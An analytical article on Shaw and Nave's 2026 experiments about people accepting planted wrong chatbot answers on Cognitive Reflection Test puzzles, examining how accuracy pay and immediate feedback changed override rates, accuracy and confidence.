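# Accuracy Pay and Immediate Feedback as Remedies for Following Wrong AI Advice

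## What counts as overriding wrong AI advice

People who consult an AI assistant often submit its answer even when it is wrong. Researchers have asked whether people would check more carefully if they were paid for correct answers and told immediately whether they were right. Shaw and Nave (2026) tested the two remedies together in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. People still followed most of the wrong advice, but they rejected 42% of it, compared with 20% without the remedies.

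The result comes from the last of three experiments in a January 2026 preprint by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania. Accuracy pay depends on whether the submitted answer is correct. Immediate feedback is the word "correct" or "incorrect" shown directly after each answer. The meaning of the 42% figure depends on how easily people could have checked the advice and on which occasions are counted in the denominator.

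### The Cognitive Reflection Test

Shaw and Nave adapted their questions from a family of puzzles that began with the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), which Frederick (2005) introduced in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*. The test has three short arithmetic problems, each of which brings a wrong answer to mind. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the question is what the ball costs.

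The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05. If the ball costs x dollars, the bat costs x + 1.00 and the two together cost 2x + 1.00 = 1.10, so x = 0.05. The answer that first comes to mind is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

Frederick had good evidence that people think of 10 cents first. It was by far the most common wrong answer. In the margins of the answer sheets he found 10 cents crossed out next to 5 cents, and never the other way round. People who answered 10 cents guessed that 92% of others would solve the problem, while people who answered 5 cents guessed 62%, presumably because they had been tempted by 10 cents themselves. The arithmetic seems to be a smaller obstacle than noticing the error. Far fewer people go wrong when a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel, a problem with the same form but no answer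 that comes to mind immediately. And nearly everyone who avoids "10 cents" in the original problem gives the right answer.

Many capable people don't notice it. Frederick found that 3,428 respondents, mostly American university students, solved an average of 1.24 out of 3 problems, and a third solved none.

Two features make the test useful for studying AI advice. Each question has one right answer, so a researcher can score every response without a judgment call. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out how much harder this becomes with life choices or ethical judgments, where nobody has a clear benchmark for "correct". And most adults can check a proposed answer in a few seconds by adding two prices, with no expert knowledge. A person who submits "10 cents" on an assistant's word has usually passed up a check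 that was well within reach. (Usually, because the items do take some facility with numbers, and a few people will lack it.)

Many participants have now seen the original three problems before, so researchers write variants. *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour* (2026), a study of cooperation in an economic game, includes one about elves: if three elves wrap three toys in an hour, how many elves does it take to wrap six toys in two hours? The correct answer is three, but six is tempting. Shaw and Nave used seven adapted items and had participants type their answers instead of picking from a list.

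### How researchers plant wrong advice

On its own, a current chatbot would seldom get such questions wrong. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026) reprints 2023 results from Hagendorff and colleagues, in which people answered 38% of 150 new CRT-type questions correctly and GPT-4 answered 96% correctly. An experimenter who waited for natural mistakes would collect very few, and they would cluster on unusual questions.

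Shaw and Nave built a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4o into each page of the survey and gave the model hidden instructions for each question. When a participant asked about the question on the page, the assistant gave, at random, either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short, confident explanation in both cases. On any other subject it behaved as usual. Participants could leave the chat closed or question it at length, and they could submit any answer they liked.

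The experimenter sets the assistant to give a wrong answer on faulty trials and the right answer on accurate trials. Questions were assigned to the two types at random, and each person saw both types, so a difference in accuracy between them must come from the advice rather than from the people or the questions.

One drawback of this method is that about half of the assistant's answers were wrong, far more than anyone would expect from a commercial chatbot on simple sums. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice and found that seven simulated the AI in some way. They accept this as established practice but doubt that it fully reproduces how people behave with a real system. Another complication, specific to the CRT, is that the planted error is the same number many participants would have come up with on their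 own.

### Following, overriding and being right

Participants follow the AI if they consult it and submit its answer, and override it if they submit a different answer, whether or not that answer is right. Both terms apply only to participants who opened the chat, since the others never saw the advice. A participant who rejects the AI's wrong answer of "10 cents" but submits 15 cents has made a failed override, because the new answer is also wrong. The unaided baseline is accuracy on the same kind of question with no AI available.

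An invented example shows how the measures can give different results. There are 100 faulty trials, each with a different person. Fifty people open the chat. Of these, 40 follow the wrong advice, 8 override it and answer correctly, and 2 override it and answer wrongly. The other 50 never open the chat, and 23 of them answer correctly, which is close to the rate for people working unaided.

| What the person did | Trials | Correct answers |
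|---|---|---|
| Opened the chat and followed | 40 | 0 |
| Opened the chat and overrode correctly | 8 | 8 |
| Opened the chat, failed override | 2 | 0 |
| Left the chat closed | 50 | 23 |
| All faulty trials | 100 | 31 |

The override rate is 10 out of 50, or 20%, and accuracy is 31 out of 100, or 31%. The override rate measures what people do with wrong advice after seeing it. Accuracy measures how often the whole group answers correctly when the assistant is wrong, including the people who never consulted it, who gave most of the correct answers in the table.

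The override rate and accuracy can each change without the other. If the 50 people who left the chat closed worked harder and got 33 right instead of 23, accuracy would rise to 41% while the override rate stayed at 20%. If ten of the 40 followers rejected the advice but still got the sum wrong, the override rate would double to 40% while accuracy stayed at 31%. Readers can therefore infer little from a doubling of overrides about how many more answers were right.

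Another weakness of the override rate is that it includes only people who choose to open the chat. If five of the 40 followers stopped opening it, the rate would rise from 10 in 50 (20%) to 10 in 45 (22%), though nobody had become better at spotting a bad answer.

### Why a high override rate is not enough

A person who rejects all of the assistant's advice has an override rate of 100% on faulty trials, which looks perfect. But they also reject all the right advice, and since each question has only one right answer, each of those rejections is an error. Rejecting everything involves no judgment about the advice, and neither does following everything. Over an even mix of faulty and accurate trials, a person who rejects everything gets at most half of the answers right, and a person who follows everything gets exactly half.

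A remedy should produce selective override, meaning that people reject wrong advice more often without rejecting right advice more often. Suppose a remedy raises the override rate on faulty trials from 20% to 40%. If overrides on accurate trials stay at 7%, people have become better at telling good advice from bad, but if those overrides also rise, from 7% to 27%, people have only become warier of the assistant in general. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) formalizes this distinction by separating the probability that a person follows the AI from the person's difficulty in telling when to. Testing a remedy therefore requires both faulty and accurate trials, because more overrides on faulty trials could result from either better discernment or general distrust.

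### When following counts as overreliance

Overreliance is following AI advice where one's own judgment would have done better. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) defines it the same way, comparing the AI's advice with the answer the person would have reached alone. Much of the literature uses a looser definition. Raees and Papangelis found that ten of their 22 studies counted any acceptance of wrong advice as overreliance, whatever the person had thought beforehand. Another ten were stricter and counted it only when the person was right at first and then switched to the AI's wrong answer.

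The choice of definition changes how some answers to the bat-and-ball problem are classified. Someone might think "10 cents", open the chat, read "10 cents" and submit it. This counts as over-reliance under the loose definition but not under the strict one, because the person would have been wrong without the advice.

The choice of definition can also greatly change how large the problem appears. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, applied the strict definition and found that the AI misled people on 1.7% of the occasions when they were initially right. This figure isn't comparable to Shaw and Nave's 20% and 42%, which come from a different task and are percentages of the faulty trials on which people opened the chat.

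To apply the strict definition, researchers have to collect an answer before showing the advice, as 20 of the 22 studies in the review did. Shaw and Nave instead let participants open the chat before thinking about the question. This is closer to how people use chatbots, but it leaves no record of what each person would have answered alone, so they can measure overreliance only for the group, by comparison with the unaided baseline.

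Shaw and Nave define cognitive surrender as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, but they measure it as following a wrong answer. A participant who read the explanation closely and found it convincing therefore counts the same as one who copied the answer without reading. Across all three experiments in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, when people consulted the assistant and it was wrong, they followed its answer on 73.2% of trials, which were classed as surrender. They rejected the answer and got the problem right on 19.7%, and rejected it but still got the problem wrong on 7.1%. These failed overrides make up more than a quarter of all overrides.

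### The starting point: Study 1

In their first experiment, Shaw and Nave tested how people behave without any special pay or feedback. They recruited 359 people through a university laboratory and randomly assigned 121 to a group with no AI and 238 to a group that had the chat window. Everyone worked through the seven questions.

| Measure | No AI | Accurate trials | Faulty trials |
|---|---|---|---|
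| Opened the chat | – | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| Followed, once the chat was open | – | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Overrode, once the chat was open | – | 7.3% | 20.2% |
| Accuracy over all trials | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |

Participants opened the chat about equally often on trials with right and wrong advice, as expected, since they could not know in advance which kind they were facing. Once they opened it, they followed four out of five wrong answers. They rejected wrong advice nearly three times as often as right advice, but still missed most of the errors on questions where a few seconds of addition would have revealed them.

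The accuracy gap, the difference in users' accuracy between accurate and faulty trials, was 39.5 percentage points. It would be zero if people used the assistant only to prompt their own reasoning and always reached the same answer. The figure includes people who had the chat window available but left it closed, so the gap must have been wider among those who used the assistant.

The baseline also allows a rough estimate of true overreliance, where people follow wrong advice but would have been right without it. People opened the chat on 52.8% of faulty trials and followed the advice on 79.8% of those, so they submitted the planted error on about 42% of all faulty trials. Yet accuracy on faulty trials was only 14 points below the unaided baseline. Unless the chat also helped some people find answers they would not have found alone, only about a third of those who followed wrong advice would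 have answered correctly on their own. The rest would have been wrong anyway, many presumably with the same tempting number. The 79.8% is therefore a sound measure of how rarely people caught the error, but it overstates the damage the advice did.

Right advice raised accuracy 25 points above the baseline, which was more than wrong advice lowered it. With the two kinds of trial weighted equally, people with the assistant answered about 51% of questions correctly, a few points more than people without it, even though the assistant was wrong half the time, so opening the chat was not obviously a mistake for participants.

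Participants could not tell when the assistant had given them wrong answers. Those with the assistant rated their confidence in their answers at 77.0% on average, against 65.3% for those without it, and confidence was not reliably lower among people who had seen more faulty trials. People who scored higher on a scale of trust in AI opened the chat more often and followed more of its wrong answers, so the override rate describes people who were more trusting to begin with.

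## The experiment that combined accuracy pay with immediate feedback

Participants in Study 1 earned no bonus for right answers and received no feedback on their performance. In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave added both. They predicted that people would adopt fewer of the assistant's wrong answers because the money would give them a reason to check its answers and the feedback would let them adjust their approach.

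The 450 participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money, and were randomly assigned to a treated group or a control group. Everyone answered seven adapted CRT questions. Six came with the same optional chat window as in Study 1. The other, placed at random in the sequence, had no chat, so everyone answered at least one question unaided.

People in the treated group earned $0.20 for each correct answer (up to $1.40), plus entry in a $20 lottery, and received immediate feedback. The control group got neither the bonus nor the feedback. Both groups rated their confidence after every answer, before the treated group saw its feedback.

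### What changed

| Measure | Control | Pay and feedback | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrode wrong advice, once the chat was open | 20.0% | 42.3% | +22.3 |
| Followed right advice, once the chat was open | 87.6% | 92.2% | +4.6 |
| Accuracy on faulty trials | 30.7% | 45.5% | +14.8 |
| Accuracy on accurate trials | 68.5% | 81.0% | +12.5 |
| Accuracy on all trials with the chat available | 49.6% | 63.3% | +13.7 |
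| Accuracy with no AI available | 42.4% | 64.2% | +21.8 |

Every row improved. Over the seven questions, the treated group got about one more right than the control group, 4.4 against 3.4.

The first two rows show selective override, since the treated group rejected more wrong advice and less right advice than the control group. The treated group rejected 42.3% of wrong advice and 7.8% of right advice. The control group rejected 20.0% of wrong advice and 12.4% of right advice, a difference that was not statistically significant in Shaw and Nave's model. The laboratory volunteers in Study 1 had also rejected 20.0% of wrong advice, but only 7.3% of right advice.

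In the methods text of the preprint version dated 11 January 2026, Shaw and Nave mistakenly swap the group sizes, reporting 238 people in the treated group and 212 in the control group. The published standard errors, which measure how much a percentage would vary from one sample to the next, fit only if these numbers are reversed. For a yes-or-no outcome, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the proportion and n is the number of answers. The treated group's unaided accuracy of 64.2% has a published standard error of 3.3 points, which fits 212 people; 238 would give 3.1. The control group's 42.4% has a published standard error of 3.2 points, which fits 238 people; 212 would give 3.4.

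The reported percentages fit a treated group of 212 people and a control group of 238, since 136 out of 212 is 64.2% and 101 out of 238 is 42.4%. With the sizes swapped, no whole number of people in either group rounds to the reported percentage. A note to a later chart in the preprint also counts 212 unaided trials with pay and feedback, one for each treated person. The error in the group sizes doesn't change any of the percentages, but anyone who reworks the results should use these sizes.

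### Did people surrender less?

Shaw and Nave describe the experiment under the heading "Incentives and Feedback Reduce Cognitive Surrender". The heading is right if surrender means following a wrong answer after opening the chat, since that rate fell from 80.0% to 57.7%.

Shaw and Nave put more weight on another sign of surrender when they explain their work to outsiders. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”* (2026), Nave said that people will naturally do better when the AI is right. He called it the key finding that they do worse than with no AI at all when it is wrong. Testing this requires comparing faulty trials with the unaided baseline. On the same call, Shaw was much more reserved about Study 3 than the heading suggests. He said that pay had shifted the baseline, but that the presence of AI still "really dictated performance."

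The numbers support the cooler account.

| Compared with working unaided | Control | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Points lost when the advice was wrong | 11.7 | 18.7 |
| Loss as a share of the answers people got right unaided | 28% | 29% |
| Points gained when the advice was right | 26.1 | 16.8 |
| Gain as a share of the answers people got wrong unaided | 45% | 47% |

Advice had almost the same proportional effect in both groups. Wrong advice eliminated somewhat more than a quarter of the answers people would otherwise have got right, and right advice corrected a little under half of those they would otherwise have got wrong. Pay and feedback made people much better at the puzzles but left the influence of the assistant's advice about the same.

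These proportions are rough, because each person answered only one question unaided. The loss from wrong advice was 7 points larger in the treated group, but the margin of error on that difference is about 10 points either way, so it does not show that the treatment made wrong advice more harmful. The difference also shrinks when the treated group is compared with the control participants of all three experiments together. Those participants lost about 15 points to wrong advice, which is a third of their unaided accuracy, while the treated group lost 29% of theirs. Neither comparison gives good evidence that the treatment reduced the harm.

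*Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), a Wharton Executive Education article for managers, presents the experiment as the optimistic finding in the research because people with pay and feedback were far more likely to override incorrect advice. The article also quotes Nave's standard that a good AI system helps people when it is right and does them no harm when it is wrong. The experiment looks less encouraging by that standard, because the treated group still fell 18.7 points short of it.

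The better people become at a task, the less an unreliable assistant has to offer them and the more it can spoil. Control participants answered 49.6% of questions correctly with the chat available and 42.4% without it, so they gained from an assistant that was wrong half the time. Treated participants scored 63.3% with it and 64.2% without it and gained nothing. If these gains and losses held at other levels of reliability, the assistant would have needed to be right on about 31% of questions to be worth having for the control group, and on about 53% for the treated group. (They probably would not hold exactly, because people would presumably come to treat a more reliable assistant differently.)

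### Why rejecting more wrong advice did not reduce the damage

People given accuracy pay and feedback overrode wrong advice twice as often, yet they still lost as much accuracy to it. Part of the explanation is that the override rate leaves out everyone who kept the chat closed. Shaw and Nave do not report how often each group opened it in Study 3, but the standard errors of the override rates allow an estimate of roughly 61% of faulty trials in the treated group and 57% in the control group. Multiplied by the rates at which people then followed the advice, these figures imply that people took a wrong answer from the assistant on about 35 of every 100 faulty trials with pay and feedback, and on about 45 without. That 10-point drop is real but smaller than the doubling of overrides suggests.

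The rest of the answer is how those people would have done alone. As in Study 1, most of the 45 in the control group who followed wrong advice would have been wrong anyway. Accuracy fell by only 11.7 points, so about a quarter of them lost a right answer. In the treated group, 35 followed wrong advice and accuracy fell by 18.7 points, so about half of them lost a right answer. These shares assume that the chat did not affect accuracy on faulty trials in any other way. Both the shares and the drops in accuracy are also uncertain because they rely on a single unaided question. But the direction makes sense, because when more people can solve a puzzle alone, more of those who follow wrong advice give up a right answer.

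So people followed the assistant's wrong advice less often, but when they did follow it, the error was more often one they could have avoided. Overreliance itself did not clearly decline.

Better puzzle-solving may not fully explain the result. Among people who opened the chat on a faulty trial, 37.1% of those given pay and feedback rejected the advice and then answered correctly, compared with about 18% of untreated participants across the three experiments. That share roughly doubled, whereas unaided accuracy rose only by about half. Treated participants may therefore have become somewhat more willing to trust their own answer over the assistant's, in addition to having a right answer more often. The difference could also reflect a different mix of people opening the chat.

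### Two statistical tests that seem to disagree

Shaw and Nave used two interaction tests to check whether the treatment had a different effect on faulty trials than on accurate ones, and the results appear to contradict each other. The difference was very large for overrides (odds ratio 8.19, 95% confidence interval 4.13 to 16.27) but not significant for accuracy (p = .609).

The tests can both be right because better judgment affects override rates and accuracy differently. People who get better at judging the advice override it more often on faulty trials and less often on accurate ones, and an interaction test detects this difference. Their accuracy, however, rises on both kinds of trial, because rejecting wrong advice and accepting right advice both lead to a correct answer. Accuracy rose by 14.8 points on faulty trials and 12.5 on accurate trials, which left very little difference for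 the test to detect. Better judgment could therefore easily appear in the accuracy figures as a general improvement.

The accuracy figures also include the roughly four in ten trials where participants didn't open the chat. Shaw and Nave separate out the people who used the chat once or never, whom they call Independents. With pay and feedback, the Independents' accuracy rose from 44.7% to 64.6%, and by about the same amount whether the assistant was set to be right or wrong. Their gain therefore raises the overall accuracy figures for both settings.

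The accuracy gap was 37.8 points in the control group and 35.5 in the treated group, and the margin of error on the difference is about 7 points. The true effect could therefore be a worthwhile reduction or a small increase. This means the .609 is not evidence that people were no more selective, nor is the override result evidence that they had become less dependent on the assistant's accuracy.

Among the people who used the assistant most, the treatment's apparent effect depends on the unit of measurement. For those who opened the chat on at least two questions, accuracy on accurate trials was 77.2% in the control group and 84.8% in the treated group. On faulty trials, it was 26.8% and 40.6%. The gap between accurate and faulty trials was therefore about 50 percentage points without the treatment and about 44 with it, which looks like modest progress.

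Measured in odds, the treatment seems to have barely narrowed the gap between users' performance with right and wrong advice. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. In Shaw and Nave's model, a frequent user's odds were about 26 times as high with right advice as with wrong advice in the control group, and about 24 times as high in the treated group. Odds and percentage points give different pictures because the same gain in points raises the odds more when accuracy is already high. Going from 77.2% to 84.8% adds fewer than eight points, but it removes a third of the remaining errors. Neither scale is the correct one, but points are more useful to an employer who wants to know how many more mistakes will occur when the assistant is wrong.

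People counted as frequent users because of what they did after the treatment had begun, so frequent users in the two groups may have been different kinds of people. Shaw and Nave found no sign that pay and feedback changed the accuracy gap differently for frequent users and Independents (p = .534), but they describe the test as exploratory.

### Confidence

People rated their confidence higher when the assistant was available, averaging 82.2% on those questions and 77.5% on the question without it. Their ratings did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice, although their accuracy was about 37 points lower when the advice was wrong.

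Pay and feedback did not reliably change confidence either, though the estimated effect was slightly negative (p = .066). The treated group was less overconfident than the control group because its accuracy rose by almost 14 points with no matching rise in confidence.

Shaw and Nave asked for a rating after each question here, not just once at the end as in Study 1, so they could also check whether ratings tracked accuracy from question to question. A rating 10 points higher went with 22% higher odds of being right. People could evidently tell to some degree which answers were doubtful, but this did not help them spot the faulty trials as a group.

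### The three experiments together

Shaw and Nave then pooled the data from all three experiments and a small online repeat of Study 1, totaling 1,372 people and 9,593 trials. The pooled data include one condition meant to encourage careful thought and another, in Study 2, meant to prevent it by giving participants only 30 seconds per question.

The odds of a correct answer were 15.5 times as high with right advice as with wrong advice under ordinary conditions, 14.3 times as high under time pressure, and 11.1 times as high with pay and feedback. The confidence interval for the last ratio runs from 6.5 to 18.8, which includes 15.5, so the pooled data do not show that pay and feedback weakened the assistant's influence. Shaw and Nave conclude that the assistant's accuracy mattered far more than either the time limit or the money and feedback. That is fair for accuracy in these experiments,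 but the ratio combines the help people got from right advice, which most would want to keep, with the harm they suffered from wrong advice.

They also took the faulty trials in which people opened the chat and grouped them by what happened next. The split differed greatly between conditions.

| Faulty trials with the chat open | Followed the wrong answer | Overrode it correctly | Failed override |
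|---|---|---|---|
| All three experiments | 73.2% | 19.7% | 7.1% |
| Pay and feedback | 57.9% | 37.1% | about 5% |
| 30-second limit | about 80% | 6.2% | 13.8% |

With pay and feedback, close to nine in ten overrides ended in the right answer, compared with fewer than a third under the time limit. People in a hurry who distrusted the assistant often had no better answer of their own, whereas those given pay and feedback had usually worked the problem out or found the answer in some other way. This is further reason to think that the extra overrides in Study 3 came mostly from knowing the answer rather than from general suspicion.

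As in Study 1, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. People who scored higher on a scale of how much they enjoy thinking, or on a short test of reasoning ability, were less likely to follow them. These are correlations, since the experimenters could not assign how much people trusted AI.

Shaw and Nave call the correct overrides "cognitive offloading" and say that pay and feedback raised offloading by about 19 percentage points. The label is hard to defend because they define offloading as strategic delegation, in which a person hands part of a task to a tool, such as a calculator, while continuing to reason. A person who reads the AI's answer of "10 cents", rejects it and works out 5 cents has not delegated any part of the final answer. The preprint also lists ways people can combine their own thinking with AI, and it puts overriding the AI under a separate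 heading for mixed routes.

The label also misses most of what offloading would look like in practice. Someone who asks the assistant, checks its sum and accepts a right answer has delegated sensibly, but the split leaves out the accurate trials, where this happens. Someone who spots the assistant's error but makes their own arithmetic mistake is counted as a failed override, even if they used the assistant in the same way as a person who got the sum right. The 37.1% is a useful measure of how often people rejected a wrong answer and found the right one, but it does not measure how often they delegated well.

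### Pay and feedback came together

In Study 3, Shaw and Nave gave the treated group both accuracy pay and immediate feedback and the control group neither, so nobody can tell from the results which remedy caused the effect. Finding out would have required two more groups, one receiving only the pay and the other only the feedback. One remedy could have caused the whole effect, or each might have worked only when combined with the other.

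The pay and the feedback could have produced the same results in different ways. The money may have made people try harder. People may have learned from seeing "Incorrect" that the assistant makes mistakes, or that the puzzles contain traps. Knowing about the traps would help even without an assistant. Scores also rose substantially on the unaided question, where there was no advice to judge, so at least some of the effect had nothing to do with how people judged AI advice.

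Comparing the groups question by question could partly separate the effects of the two remedies. Nobody had received feedback before answering the first question, so a difference between the groups on that question would come from the money or from expecting feedback. If the difference grew over later questions, learning from feedback would be a likely cause. Each comparison would be imprecise, though, because it would use only one answer per person.

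Shaw and Nave included feedback because they reasoned that if people deferred to the assistant mainly because they believed it was accurate, direct evidence of its mistakes should weaken their deference. The treated group still followed most wrong advice, but they had little evidence to learn from. Each person had six questions with the chat available, and the assistant was wrong on half of them. Given the estimated rate of opening the chat, an average participant copied a wrong answer and then read "incorrect" about once in the whole experiment. A person could reasonably put one bad answer down to chance, so the result is only weak evidence that something other than a belief in the assistant's accuracy led people to defer.

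### Online participants could have looked the answers up

In Study 1, Shaw and Nave seated people in private cubicles at a university laboratory. In Study 3, everyone took part online, on their own computer, and was told not to use outside help. Only the treated group had a financial reason to ignore that instruction.

Rewording the puzzles makes the answers harder to find with a search engine, but it doesn't stop participants from pasting a question into another chatbot, which would rarely get it wrong. A participant who did this would answer the unaided question correctly, reject the planted errors and accept the right advice. They would look the same in the data as someone who had learned to check the assistant carefully.

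Cheating is unlikely to explain the whole rise in unaided accuracy from 42.4% to 64.2%. About 38% of the treated group would have had to look up the answer, on top of any cheating in the control group, for a bonus of 20 cents and a place in a lottery. But even if only one treated person in ten did so, that would add nearly 6 points, more than a quarter of the rise. It would also distort the comparison between groups, because the treated group's "unaided" baseline would include answers from an AI. Repeating the experiment in the laboratory would deal with the problem.

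### The choice to open the chat

The 20% and the 42% describe only people who opened the chat. They chose to open it after the money and the feedback had begun to influence them, so treatment may have affected who did. The people who opened the chat may therefore differ between the two groups, even though random assignment made the full groups alike at the start.

If some treated participants, with money at stake, solved the puzzle first and opened the chat only to confirm their answer, they would accept right advice and reject wrong advice almost every time. Adding these people to the chat users would produce the pattern in the results, a higher override rate on faulty trials and a lower one on accurate trials, even if no one changed how they judge the assistant's answers. If the most capable people instead stopped opening the chat, the override rate on faulty trials would fall.

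Other research gives good reason to expect some change in who asks the AI for advice. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) found that people sought AI advice less when they earned money for accuracy and lost it for mistakes. Study 3 had no penalty for a wrong answer, and its participants do not seem to have cut back in the same way. The standard errors imply that, across both kinds of trial, the treated group opened the chat on about 60% of questions and the control group on 57%. It is therefore unlikely that many people stopped using the assistant, but the treatment could still have changed who opened the chat, on which questions, and whether they had already worked out an answer.

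In Dolan (2026), *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*, Shaw defends making the chat optional. He argues that showing people a ready-made AI answer differs from letting them decide whether, when and how to consult a live assistant. He has a point, since that decision is part of how people use chatbots. But because the chat is optional, researchers should not compare interventions by the override rate alone. This matters because Nave, in Knowledge at Wharton's *Is AI Changing How We Make Decisions?*, recommends using the design to test interventions. Researchers could keep the randomly assigned groups intact by counting how often people submit the planted error across all faulty trials, whether or not they opened the chat. They could also ask some participants for an answer before the chat becomes available, which would show who had already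 solved the problem but might also prompt those participants to think harder.

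## Why people keep using the tool while checking it more

Participants in Study 3 decided whether to open the chat with the assistant and whether to submit the answer it gave them. Pay and feedback seem to have changed the second decision but had little effect on the first. The treated group rejected twice as much wrong advice as the control group, but apparently opened the chat about as often. Considering the money and effort involved, a sensible person can have good reason to keep asking an assistant even after learning that it makes mistakes.

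### Consulting and accepting are separate decisions

Opening the chat and accepting its answers were separate decisions even in Study 1, where nobody received accuracy pay or feedback. People who scored higher on a scale of how much they enjoy thinking opened the chat less often, but Shaw and Nave found no reliable difference in how readily they accepted its answers. People who dislike uncertainty did not open the chat more often, but they accepted more of what it told them. People who did better on a short reasoning test may have opened it somewhat less (p = .062), but the evidence was clearer that they followed fewer wrong answers. Each additional standard deviation on the test was associated with 77% lower odds of following one. Of the four traits, only trust in AI was clearly associated with both opening the chat more often and accepting more of its answers.

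The evidence that people in Study 3 kept using the assistant is indirect. Shaw and Nave report that people in Study 2 opened the chat on 53.9% of questions without a time limit and 49.9% with one, but their main text gives no such comparison for Study 3. One chart of the pooled data shows how often individual participants used the chat in each condition, but it gives no averages. On the call hosted by The Capitol Forum, Shaw said "we still saw people going to AI, consulting it", without giving numbers.

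The earlier estimates that the treated group opened the chat on about 60% of questions and the control group on 57% came from the published standard errors. Based on the same standard errors, about 25% of the treated group and 28% of the control group opened the chat once or never. This second estimate is probably close, because the trial counts behind it add up to within 1% of the true totals. Both calculations suggest steady or slightly higher use with pay and feedback, though neither rules out a change of a few points.

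### When accepting an answer is worth it

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, derive a rule for when a person who cares about both money and effort should accept an AI's answer. They build on a framework that Gagan Bansal and colleagues set out in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020). The person can either accept the AI's answer or solve the problem alone, and solving takes more effort. The rule uses five quantities:

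- P_AI is the chance that the AI's answer is right.
- P_H is the chance that the person is right when solving alone.
- γ (gamma) is the reward for a right answer.
- β (beta) is the penalty for a wrong answer.
- λ (lambda) is the effort of solving, expressed in money.

On average, the two options are worth:

Accepting: P_AI × γ − (1 − P_AI) × β

Solving: P_H × γ − (1 − P_H) × β − λ

Subtracting the second from the first leaves (P_AI − P_H)(γ + β) + λ. Accepting is at least as good as solving when this is zero or more, which gives the rule:

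**Accept if P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)**

If solving took no effort, people should accept the AI's answer whenever the AI was at least as accurate as they were. Because solving does take effort, they should also accept answers from an AI that is somewhat less accurate. Effort matters less as the stake γ + β, the difference in money between being right and being wrong, gets larger.

In Study 3, a right answer earned 20 cents (leaving aside the lottery), a wrong answer carried no penalty, and the treated group got 64% right unaided. Suppose a user would give up 5 cents to avoid the effort of solving. They should then accept the assistant's answer if they think its chance of being right is above a bar of 0.64 − 5/20 = 0.39. A user who thinks the assistant is right half the time should accept, because accepting earns 10 cents on average, while solving is worth 7.8 cents (12.8 cents in average pay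 minus 5 for effort). If the user would give up only 1 cent to avoid the effort, the bar rises to 0.59 and solving is worth 11.8 cents, so the same user should work alone. Accepting becomes the better choice once the effort is valued at more than 2.8 cents. A user who thinks the assistant is right 90% of the time should accept in either case and at any level of pay, because the bar can never rise above 0.64.

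These effort costs are invented but not unreasonably high. For someone who could earn $12 an hour elsewhere, 5 cents equals 15 seconds of work and 1 cent equals 3 seconds.

Holstein and colleagues conclude that people can over-rely on AI even when they know exactly how accurate it is. In the 5-cent example, the user knows that the assistant is 14 percentage points less accurate than they are, but that difference is worth only 2.8 cents. Raising the reward to about 36 cents would persuade this user to solve the problem alone. Higher accuracy pay can reduce over-reliance but never eliminate it, because any effort cost makes people willing to accept an assistant somewhat less accurate than they are. A separate bonus for correct answers that people work out themselves could eliminate it. By the same reasoning, that bonus would have to equal λ/P_H, or 7.8 cents in the example.

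The rule assumes that people know both probabilities. The assistant in Study 3 sounded confident whether it was right or wrong, so P_AI has to represent how likely the user thinks the assistant is to be right. The stake also has to include more than money. Control participants earned nothing extra for a right answer, so if they cared only about money, they should have accepted any advice that saved them effort. Instead, they left the chat closed on about four in ten questions and rejected a fifth of the wrong advice they saw. People evidently like being right, and a 20-cent bonus gives them another reason to try.

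A person's own accuracy can also change. People in the control group got only 42% right unaided. At that level, a user who thinks the assistant is right half the time should accept its answer, even if solving the problem alone takes no effort. Pay and feedback may therefore have led people to reject more advice partly by making their own answers more accurate.

### Checking costs less than solving

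The rule leaves out an option that matters a great deal on the CRT. A person who reads that the ball costs 10 cents can spot the error by totaling the two prices, without first solving the problem. Adding this option takes a further formula, which is a simplification and not part of the model in *When Thinking Pays Off*:

**Check if (error rate) × (chance of catching an error) × (stake) > cost of checking**

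Catching an error here means rejecting the wrong answer and finding the right one, because participants in Study 3 earned nothing for replacing one wrong answer with another. If the assistant is wrong half the time, the user catches 40% of its errors, and a right answer pays 20 cents, then a check is worth 0.5 × 0.4 × 20 = 4 cents. The 40% is close to the observed rate, since treated participants who opened the chat and got wrong advice still answered correctly 37% of the time. Some of them presumably didn't check, so those who did may have caught more.

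A careless check can also make someone reject a correct answer. Treated participants rejected about 8% of correct advice. If all those rejections came from careless checks, they would reduce the value of checking by 0.5 × 0.08 × 20 = 0.8 cents, from 4 cents to 3.2.

The table compares the three options for a user who correctly believes that the assistant is wrong half the time. It assumes that solving costs 5 cents of effort and that asking and checking together cost 2 cents.

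| What the user does | Chance of being right | Average bonus | Effort | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts without checking | 50% | 10.0 cents | 0 | 10.0 cents |
| Solves alone | 64% | 12.8 cents | 5.0 cents | 7.8 cents |
| Asks, then checks | 66% | 13.2 cents | 2.0 cents | 11.2 cents |

This user does best by continuing to ask an assistant they know is unreliable. Almost all the advantage over working alone comes from saved effort, since asking and checking is only 2 points more accurate. That fits Study 3, where treated participants did no better with the chat available than without it but still seem to have used it on most questions. But for a user who can solve the puzzles with 1 cent of effort, working alone is worth 11.8 cents, and opening the chat wastes a little time.

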